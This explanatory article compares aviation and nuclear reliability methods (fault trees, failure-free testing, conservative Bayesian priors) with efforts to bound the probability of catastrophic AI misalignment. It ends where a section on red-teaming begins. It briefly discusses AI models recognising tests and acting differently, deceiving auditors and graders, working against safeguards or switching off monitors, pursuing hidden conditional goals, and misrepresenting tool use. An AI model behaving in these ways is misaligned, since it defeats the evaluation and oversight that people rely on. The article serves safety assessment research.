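# Estimating the probability of catastrophic AI misalignment without failure statistics

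## What aviation and nuclear safety numbers rest on, and what misalignment lacks

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. The misalignment is catastrophic when it leads to mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, companies and governments want to know how probable that is, and some want to keep the probability below a stated limit, as regulators of airliners and nuclear reactors do. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe through misalignment, so nobody can estimate the probability by counting catastrophes and dividing by the number of opportunities for one. Several methods stand in for counting: tests in which nothing goes wrong, forecasts from deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, expert judgement, chains of estimated steps, and graded confidence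 in a safety argument. Aviation and nuclear safety figures are the natural standard of comparison for these methods. Those figures are also extrapolated well beyond what anyone has counted, but the extrapolation starts from counts.

### The terms

Probability estimates usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. The cases treated as comparable are called the reference class, and the estimate depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Catastrophic misalignment has no past occurrences in any reference class, and the choice of class is open to dispute. Most AI systems released so far could not have killed large numbers of people or seized control of anything even if they had tried, so their clean record is very weak evidence about systems that could.

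Safety regulators use numerical tolerance claims, which are more specific. Each gives an upper bound on the probability of a named event per unit of exposure, and a level of confidence in that bound. For example, a developer might claim with 95% confidence that the probability of its model causing more than a thousand deaths in one year of deployment, by acting against the developer's intentions, is below one in a million.

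The unit of exposure is the part of the claim that is easiest to overlook. If a model holds a billion conversations a day, a probability of one in a billion per conversation allows one such event a day on average. The definition of the event also matters. In aviation, a "catastrophic" failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and the probability tolerated for that event can't be applied to human extinction.

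Confidence is the part people most often leave out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that nobody can be certain a claim of this sort is true, because there is always some doubt about the evidence and the assumptions. An engineer can defend only a claim together with a stated confidence in it. The two are different kinds of probability. The bound in the claim concerns a frequency in the world, such as how often a given valve sticks per thousand hours of use, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has measured it. The confidence is a person's or committee's degree of belief, which changes as evidence comes in even though the valve stays the same.

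A 10% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is entirely a degree of belief, because there is no long run of similar centuries in which one in ten goes badly. The estimate still has meaning, since a person can act on it and others can check how accurate that person's judgements on other questions have been. But the outcome cannot be used to correct the estimate unless the catastrophe happens.

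### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by severity. A failure condition is the effect of one or more faults on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure. FAA regulations require a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the guidance interprets as an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less.

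The 10⁻⁹ figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking the total across every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

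The computer scientist John Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the same figure in a second way. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If the type has 100 possible catastrophic conditions and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, the probability of each must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The arithmetic is loose, since 100 conditions at exactly that rate would give one expected accident rather than zero. Fleets have also grown. A type with 5,000 aircraft on the same schedule would fly about 500 million hours, and a single condition exactly at the limit would have roughly a 40% chance of occurring at least once.

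The target is therefore a convention. It combines an observed accident rate with a guess about the number of hazards, and it remains in use because the FAA judges that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The agency adds that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

Engineers calculate the 10⁻⁹ figure from component failure probabilities, using a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top, list its possible causes, and then list the causes of each of those, until they reach basic failures of single components. Each branch shows whether any one cause is enough or all must occur together. Engineers then use the tree to find the smallest combinations of basic failures that would produce the condition at the top. They multiply the probabilities within each combination and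 add the results.

The FAA works through an example with seven such combinations and an average flight of 2.5 hours. In one of them, a first component fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and a second at 10⁻⁶. Over one flight the probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and their product is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. Another combination includes a latent failure, one that nobody notices when it happens. It occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour but can go undetected for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present is about 4 × 10⁻³. The other failure in that combination has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the product is 10⁻⁹.

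The probabilities of the seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is just inside the target. The imaginary design still does not comply, because some of the combinations break separate rules that limit how probable a hidden fault may be and how much may depend on the one part still working once that fault has occurred.

Component failure rates come from counting failures. The FAA wants the steady rate from the middle of a component's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in, based where possible on the service history of the same or similar parts in the same or similar conditions. Airlines can supply such data because they have run thousands of nearly identical pumps for millions of hours. Still, the FAA acknowledges that component data are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates, and it accepts a result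 within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹.

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only when the failures are independent, and even a small departure from independence can make the result far too low. Suppose that a control function has two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and that each fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, ten times better than the 10⁻⁹ target. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels together, such as the loss of a shared power supply, a fluid leak over both boxes, or a mechanic making the same mistake on each. Such failures occur at 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Independent double failures add almost nothing to this, so the total is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times worse than the first calculation. A third channel would not help if the shared cause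 disables it too. To get back to 10⁻⁹, the designers would have to show that no more than one failure in ten thousand is shared, which is hard to establish from maintenance records.

Engineers call these common-cause failures, and the FAA deals with them mostly by inspection and prohibition. Manufacturers have to examine what sits next to what in each zone of the aircraft, what a burst tyre or a bird could hit, and which design or maintenance errors could affect supposedly separate parts. If they cannot show that a set of failures is independent, it counts as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is.

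In some cases the agency does not use probabilities. It considers errors by flight crews not currently feasible to quantify. It exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare five industries in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* and find that all five likewise combine flat guarantees against the outcomes that society will not accept with probabilities for the rest.

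### Core damage, predicted and counted

Nuclear regulators have a much smaller fleet to learn from than aviation regulators do, and the accidents they worry about are rarer. Their main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) in which the fuel overheats enough to be severely damaged. The usual goal for existing plants is below 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, per reactor-year, and international advisers have recommended 10⁻⁵ for new designs. How much core damage harms the public depends mostly on what happens next, especially on whether the containment building holds.

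The first official probabilities for reactor accidents had almost no evidence behind them. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, put the probability of this accident in the range of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability.

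Fifteen years later the Commission tried to do better. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people for three years. The Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). The NRC now describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both the chance of an accident and its consequences. NRC staff have since made the technique a routine part of regulation.

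The team faced a problem similar to the one AI presents now. US commercial reactors of the relevant kind had run for some 200 reactor-years without a fuel-melting accident, but that record was too short to give a precise estimate of the accident rate. If the true rate were one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be 82%. At one per 20,000, it would be 99%.

So the team built the number out of the probabilities of smaller events. They began with an initiating fault, such as a burst coolant pipe, and drew an event tree that branched on whether the reactor shut down, the emergency cooling started and the containment held. To estimate the probability that each system would fail, they drew fault trees that traced the failure back to pumps, pipes and valves for which failure data existed. Unlike the FAA, they also estimated the probability of errors by operators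 and maintenance crews. Adding up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a molten core gave about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Rasmussen's study was poorly received. In a short history titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock recounts that outside reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". They also found that the executive summary used soothing language that glossed over the uncertainty, and the Commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and part of its core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The accident revived the use of the method, which the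 review had nearly ended.

The number was less accurate than the diagnosis. By 1979 the US fleet had probably run for a little over 400 reactor-years, so at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt by then was about 2%. One early accident proves little, but there are now nearly fifty more years of data. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine was destroyed in 1986, and in 2011 three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after a tsunami flooded the site. The table compares these accidents with rounded totals of operating experience, leaving out prototypes and minor fuel damage.

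| What one counts | Number | Reactor-years, approximate | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts in US commercial plants | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents in commercial plants worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Cores lost in commercial plants worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Estimate of 1975 | | | 1 in 20,000 |

There have been three accidents and five melted cores, which is three to five times worse than the 1975 estimate. Whether that refutes the estimate depends on which count is used. At the estimated rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce one accident on average, and three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Five or more independent melts would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time, but the three at Fukushima were not independent, because one wave disabled the cooling of all three reactors. The 1975 accident probabilities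 had a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way, which puts the count of accidents inside the range and the count of cores at its edge.

Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet design outside the study's scope, and operators everywhere changed their plants after 1979. The NRC had warned against multiplying the figure by 1,000 to get the risk from the thousand reactors that planners expected by 2000, because it expected those reactors to be different and safer.

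The estimate was off by a factor of three to five, which is respectable for a first attempt to estimate the risk of an event that no large commercial plant had suffered. Finding this out took half a century and several ruined reactors. The completeness of such a study is also always open to challenge, and the team acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that later risk assessments assume plants meet every safety requirement and have no design faults, although inspectors report thousands of violations and hundreds of design problems each year. If this is right, the assessments mostly err by underestimating the risk.

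### Software without a failure rate

Aircraft software complicates the contrast between aircraft components, which have failure records, and AI, which has none. A program does not wear out, but a flaw in it causes a failure whenever the triggering circumstances arise, in every aircraft with the same version and in both channels at once if both run the same code. The previous edition of the guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), treated software separately on the ground that it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. The 2024 edition says exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a planned and documented effort to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.

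The usual standard for software is DO-178B, since updated as DO-178C. It assigns each program a level based on the worst failure condition the program could contribute to, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The objectives cover areas such as reviews, test coverage and tracing each requirement to the code. The table pairs the probabilities in the FAA's guidance with the levels and objectives as Rushby describes them.

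| Worst failure condition | Allowed probability per flight hour, order of magnitude | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |

Nobody measures a failure probability for the software at any level, and the committee behind DO-178C cautioned against inferring a failure rate from a level. Rushby calls the arrangement a conundrum. The top two rows differ by a factor of a hundred in the allowed probability, but by only one objective in the work required (people independent of the developers must also check some of the objectives). All of the objectives concern whether the code is correct, and it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by any particular amount.

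His answer, which builds on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is that such evidence supports a different quantity: the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect).

This two-factor form is simplified for software that acts on demand, like a shutdown system; a flight control program that runs continuously needs a longer argument. Nuclear regulators in effect set the first factor, the chance that the software is flawed, to 1. They then test a protection system's software until they can put the second factor, the chance that flawed software fails, below about 10⁻³. Aviation regulators instead assume that flawed software will fail, so they rely entirely on the first factor. To reach 10⁻⁹, they would have to believe that a Level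 A program has only a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a dangerous flaw.

Rushby did not believe that flight software met the official target. From incidents in service, he estimated that recent software failed at a rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and 10⁻⁷ is already a hundred times the target. If the heavy testing of whole aircraft achieves 10⁻³ for the second factor, then Level A achieves only about 10⁻⁴ for the first. These are rough inferences from a handful of incidents.

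When Rushby wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software. That is now hard to maintain, because in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after a flight control program acting on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The program did what its specification required, which fits Rushby's finding that essentially all the failures in earlier incidents came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. Checking code against its requirements is unlikely to catch mistakes in the requirements themselves.

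Aviation therefore lets software control aircraft without a demonstrated failure probability, a practice that Littlewood and Strigini have criticised for decades. The lack of such a number cannot by itself disqualify AI. But aviation has other grounds for confidence in its software. Rushby lists the investigation of every accident and incident, a small number of experienced firms, and aircraft that change in discrete steps, with a new generation every 10 or 20 years. An AI developer that wanted the same exemption would have to present its own grounds for confidence.

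### What misalignment lacks

The most obvious thing misalignment lacks is a record of repeated events. The aviation target began with a count of crashes, and the reactor estimate began with counts of stuck valves. AI systems misbehave in small ways often enough for researchers to count, but getting from those counts to the probability of a large failure requires something like a fault tree, which shows how many small failures must coincide and in what order. Touzet and colleagues show how to draw such trees for AI, but they also note the lack of historical data to fill them in. Developers mostly measure their models' capabilities, which are sources of risk but don't give the probability of harm.

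Component statistics also depend on interchangeable units. Engineers can infer a good deal about a valve from the records of a thousand others from the same production line. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains why this inference breaks down for software. Engineers rarely make the same program twice, so evidence about one program seldom applies to another. A limited set of tests also reveals little about untested conditions, because software lacks the continuity that lets engineers interpolate between measurements of a steel beam. A developer can run a million identical copies of an AI model, and their combined record is evidence about that model under the conditions it has met. But the copies all share one design, so they count as a single sample for judging whether that design was sound.

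The same fact undermines independence. If one copy has a dangerous disposition, they all do, and a second copy set to supervise the first may share its blind spots. In the two-channel example, sharing 1% of failures made the pair fail about a thousand times as often. If half of all failures were shared, the pair would fail at 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, half the rate of a single channel. Nobody has a well-founded figure for what fraction of failures an AI system and an AI monitor would share. Touzet and colleagues also note that developers produce present models by optimisation on data, without a blueprint of the internal logic, whereas a fault tree needs components that engineers can describe and test one at a time. Unlike a burst pipe, a misaligned system might also work against the safeguards that remain.

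Aviation and nuclear safety numbers also rest on a stable design. Rasmussen's team would not extend its estimate to 25 years of new reactors. AI developers replace their models within months, and between releases they change the instructions, tools and permissions a model works with. By the time a record is long enough to support a rate, the system it describes is often out of service, and its successor may be able to do harm that the old one could not.

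Finally, a valve sticks as often on a test bench as it does in a reactor under the same conditions, whether or not anyone is watching. Engineers rely on this so completely that they seldom state it. A model may recognize or suspect that it is being evaluated, an ability known as test recognition, and it may then behave differently. Conventional engineering has had at least one similar case. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on while it ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which more hours of the same test would not have revealed.

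## What failure-free testing can show

Failure-free testing is a run of tests in which the failure of interest never occurs. It is the most direct substitute for a failure rate because it requires many trials but no failures. Simple algebra then gives an upper bound on the failure probability. This bound is useful for failures that might happen once in a few thousand trials, but showing that a failure is as rare as aviation regulators require would take an impractical number of trials. With AI models, the assumptions behind the algebra often fail before the number of trials becomes impractical.

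### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, and that no trial influences another. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

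A hundred clean trials therefore support a bound of about 3%, and a million support a bound of three in a million. A bound of 10⁻⁹ needs three billion clean trials. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the system is below the bound, which would also depend on what one believed before the test. The rule also assumes a single run whose length the tester fixed in advance. Suppose a developer patches a system and retests it until a run comes out clean, but the patches have no effect and p stays exactly at the bound. Each run has a 5% chance of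 coming out clean, so the chance of at least one clean run in 20 is 64%.

At a billion interactions a day, a bound of 10⁻⁹ per interaction still allows 365 failures a year on average. For the probability of even one failure in a year to be at most 1%, p must be below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Showing this by testing takes 1.1 × 10¹⁴ failure-free trials, equal to 300 years of the model's entire traffic.

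The amount of traffic cancels out of this calculation, so establishing a 1% limit on the yearly risk takes 300 failure-free years of use at any volume, and establishing a limit of one in a million takes three million. One failure-free year does not rule out a rate of three failures a year, at which the chance of a failure in the following year is 95%. A less pessimistic observer who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would still give only about even odds that the next year will also be failure-free.

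### Tests that last a million years

Butler and Finelli made the same point about flight software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten units. A failure-free run that supports the 10⁻⁹ target at 95% confidence would take three times as long as these averages.

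AI developers can accumulate test hours more easily because copies of a model cost little. A million copies running in parallel would accumulate 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. Butler and Finelli also note that the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If a system receives one input a month in service and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A chatbot with a billion users, by contrast, receives inputs constantly.

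Developers usually fix the faults they find during testing and then test again, and they might hope to save time by extrapolating the improvement. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the failure rate as faults are removed. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the decline fairly well.

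At ten inputs per second, the aviation target requires a failure probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the last fault repaired would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the trend holds perfectly that far out.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) extended the argument to all the evidence that engineers can collect before a system enters service. They considered long tests, growth models, calculations that give credit for redundant or deliberately different components, and arguments from good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence becomes insufficient as the requirement gets stricter. Combining them supports stronger claims, but for some real systems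 those claims still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

People can then deploy the system with limited confidence that it is safe enough, decide not to deploy it, or set a weaker requirement, at least for its early years in service. Littlewood and Strigini treat setting a weaker requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. They want that decision made openly, and they object to overstating the technical evidence so that the system seems to meet the original requirement.

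Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and found that the argument still held and that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times better than the figure for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but even a billion simulated trials without a failure leave doubt about whether the simulator is accurate and whether each output was correctly judged.

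They also rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence one wants. An AI developer who has shown a bound of one in a million for some behaviour has therefore achieved something, even if a bound on catastrophe needs far more.

### Adding what one believed beforehand

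Unlike the 3/n rule, Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers knew before the test. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and uses the test results to update it to a posterior. When a test produces no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can fully justify that shape.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor specifies only as much of the prior as the evidence supports and assumes the worst about the rest.

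Their example is a self-driving car. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The manufacturer aims to be a hundred times safer, at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the car meets this goal. That single statement is the partial prior. (The assessor also sets a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, since tyres burst even on perfect cars, but the floor makes no difference while there are no fatalities.)

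Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with this statement. Zhao and colleagues prove which one gives the least support to the claim that the rate is below some bound p, such as the human rate. That prior puts 90% probability on the design goal itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 10% on a rate just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

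The last step is to update this worst-case prior with n fatality-free miles. Writing θ for the prior confidence and ε for the design goal, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the rate is below p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A 90% prior is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence is 19 to 1, so the driving has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.1. A car at the design goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a failure, and a car slightly worse than human drivers has a 47% chance. The ratio of these chances is 2.1, which is the factor required. An assessor with a 10% prior starts from odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171 to reach the same confidence.

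| What the assessor starts with | Fatality-free miles needed to match human drivers at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No prior (the 3/n rule) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the design goal is met | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that the design goal is met | 476 million |

With a prior of about 50%, the required mileage is roughly the same as under the 3/n rule, although the two kinds of confidence differ in meaning. With a 90% prior, most of the final confidence came from the prior, and 69 million miles of driving only about doubled the odds.

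No amount of driving supports a bound tighter than the design goal. The assessor said that the rate was probably at or below the goal, but not how far below. One prior that fits this statement gives zero probability to any rate below the goal, and failure-free miles cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Even a bound 10% above the goal would take about 69 billion miles with the 90% prior, compared with 25 billion under the 3/n rule.

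Much therefore depends on where the prior comes from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, suggests starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many turned out after long use to be free of dangerous faults. For cars, the paper relies most on a separate safety subsystem that stops the vehicle. This subsystem can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods, and it need not use machine learning.

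An AI developer might be able to make a similar claim about a hard limit on what a model can reach, such as running it on a machine with no network connection. Making that claim about the model's dispositions is much harder, because nobody has a population of comparable models that later use has confirmed to be free of dangerous goals. Even for cars, Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that justifying priors strong enough for the most demanding targets was an unsolved problem.

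### Coarse records, linked trials and changing systems

Conservative inference protects the assessor against an optimistic prior, but not against a badly chosen question or a poor record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst-case prior for the claim that software will get through its next m uses without failing. This prior differs from the worst-case prior for a bound on the failure rate, so an assessor who has been cautious about one claim may not have been cautious about the other.

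The level of detail in the operating record matters once a failure occurs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. An assessor has reached 95% confidence in the monitor after a long run without failures, and then it fails once. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further successes restores the lost confidence.

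If the log also records which failure it was, the worst-case confidence can fall to zero and stay there. The assessor's prior allows that an acceptable monitor virtually never makes that particular mistake, so a single instance counts decisively against the monitor being tested. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure separately. But after an initial run of about 9 × 10¹¹ successes, recovery takes some 10¹³ more, about a thousand times as many as an assessor would estimate from a log that records only that a failure occurred. An AI developer who files a clumsy refusal and an attempt to switch off a monitor under the same heading of "policy violation" risks being too optimistic for the same reason.

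Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens when the assessor slightly doubts that trials are independent and allows each outcome to depend on the one before. As the failure-free run grows, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero. This is because a longer run is easier to explain by a lasting benign condition, such as months of good weather, than by a low failure rate. The same concern applies to a million test prompts that all come from a few templates.

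These results apply only until the system is significantly updated. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend the method to a new version of a car, or to the same car in a new country, by having the assessor state how the failure rates before and after the change are likely to be related. Miles driven before the change can then count as evidence about the car after it, but the assessor's belief about how the two rates are related also needs support.

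A growth model cannot replace that support. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues fitted several such models to 51 months of data on Waymo's test cars, during which human drivers took over 528 times. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. Even if the latest software change had made the cars far more dangerous, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure.

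### How well the assumptions fit AI models

A test run with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the mix of situations the tests were drawn from. Most safety benchmarks are collections of prompts that someone wrote or selected, so they don't represent ordinary use. They are also small. Kaur takes a benchmark of 520 prompts and compares two hypotheses: that a model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, and that it does so once in 2,000. A run with no failures is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. About 300 prompts without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a harm occurs less than once in 100 prompts. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

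OpenAI has published the most serious attempt to draw trials from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

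*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. That is good, but the errors in the tail are much larger. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in tools, and expect better engineering to reduce them. If a zero-failure bound of 3/n were too low by the same factor of about 21, the correct bound would be 63/n.

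OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur about 5,000 times daily. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had been failure-free trials of a single model, the 3/n rule would allow about 2,300 failures a day. Estimating the rate of rarer behaviour requires extrapolating beyond the sample.

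The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. A developer who tested a million conversations a day would need more than eight years to reach three billion, but models stay in use for only months. Failure rates can also change during that time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this.

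Testing also depends on recognising failures when they occur. If a grader catches only half of them, a clean run supports a bound of 6/n. If it never catches a certain kind, no run, however long, supports a bound on that kind. Using the same graders before and after release does not solve this, because a blind spot would lower the predicted and observed failure rates equally and the forecast would look accurate.

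*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound does not require testing to be free of failures, and it stays valid if the developer checks it repeatedly and stops testing when it is low enough. The paper also shows how to combine a cheap grader with trusted labels.

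In an experiment with real coding sessions, certifying that this probability was below 10% took 3,045 sessions, each with a trusted label. With an imperfect grader and random audits, 896 trusted labels were enough, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. The guarantee requires that every true failure has some chance of being audited and that the auditors recognise it, but a skilled deception might fool them as well as the grader.

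The number of trials can also be misleading if few of them contain a real opportunity for catastrophe. Suppose that a developer runs a billion clean trials, but the model could have done serious harm in only one in a million of them. The 1,000 opportunities tested support an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that the model misuses one. The overall bound of three in a billion per interaction holds while opportunities remain that rare. If the developer later gives the model new tools and permissions, and one interaction in a thousand becomes an opportunity, the overall bound rises to three in a million even though the model has not changed.

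Testers can stage more opportunities for failure, but they can't connect them to real weapons or power grids, and a model that recognises the staging may behave differently. Li and colleagues note that even with perfect realism, sampling cannot bound the expected harm if the harm from a failure has no upper bound, because an event too rare to appear in any sample could still account for most of it.

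Testing AI agents requires one more assumption, about whether a failure erases the agent's progress, because a dangerous project may take many steps and an agent can keep trying. Evaluators often divide such a project into milestones and start the agent at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what evaluators can claim if the agent never reaches any milestone. With four milestones and ten unsuccessful tries at each, they can claim with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole project is at most 1%. That claim covers at least 169 further tries at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

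Both figures assume that each step's success rate in deployment is no higher than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The tests do not check this assumption, and it isn't enough for it to hold on average. Suppose a hidden condition is present in one campaign out of a hundred and makes every step succeed, while without it every step fails. Each step, tried from a fresh start, succeeds 1% of the time, so an evaluator who assumed independence would expect an agent to complete two steps in a row once in 10,000 campaigns. The agent would actually do so once in 100. A harmful goal that a model pursues only in certain circumstances would be such a condition.

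## Forecasting rare behaviour from red-team tests

Random testing is unlikely to expose a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system behave badly, has a better chance. But a red team that finds nothing has not measured a failure rate. Researchers have worked out ways to turn such a search into a forecast, and some of the forecasts have been fairly accurate for the inputs and behaviours they covered.

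### Why a fruitless search is not a rate

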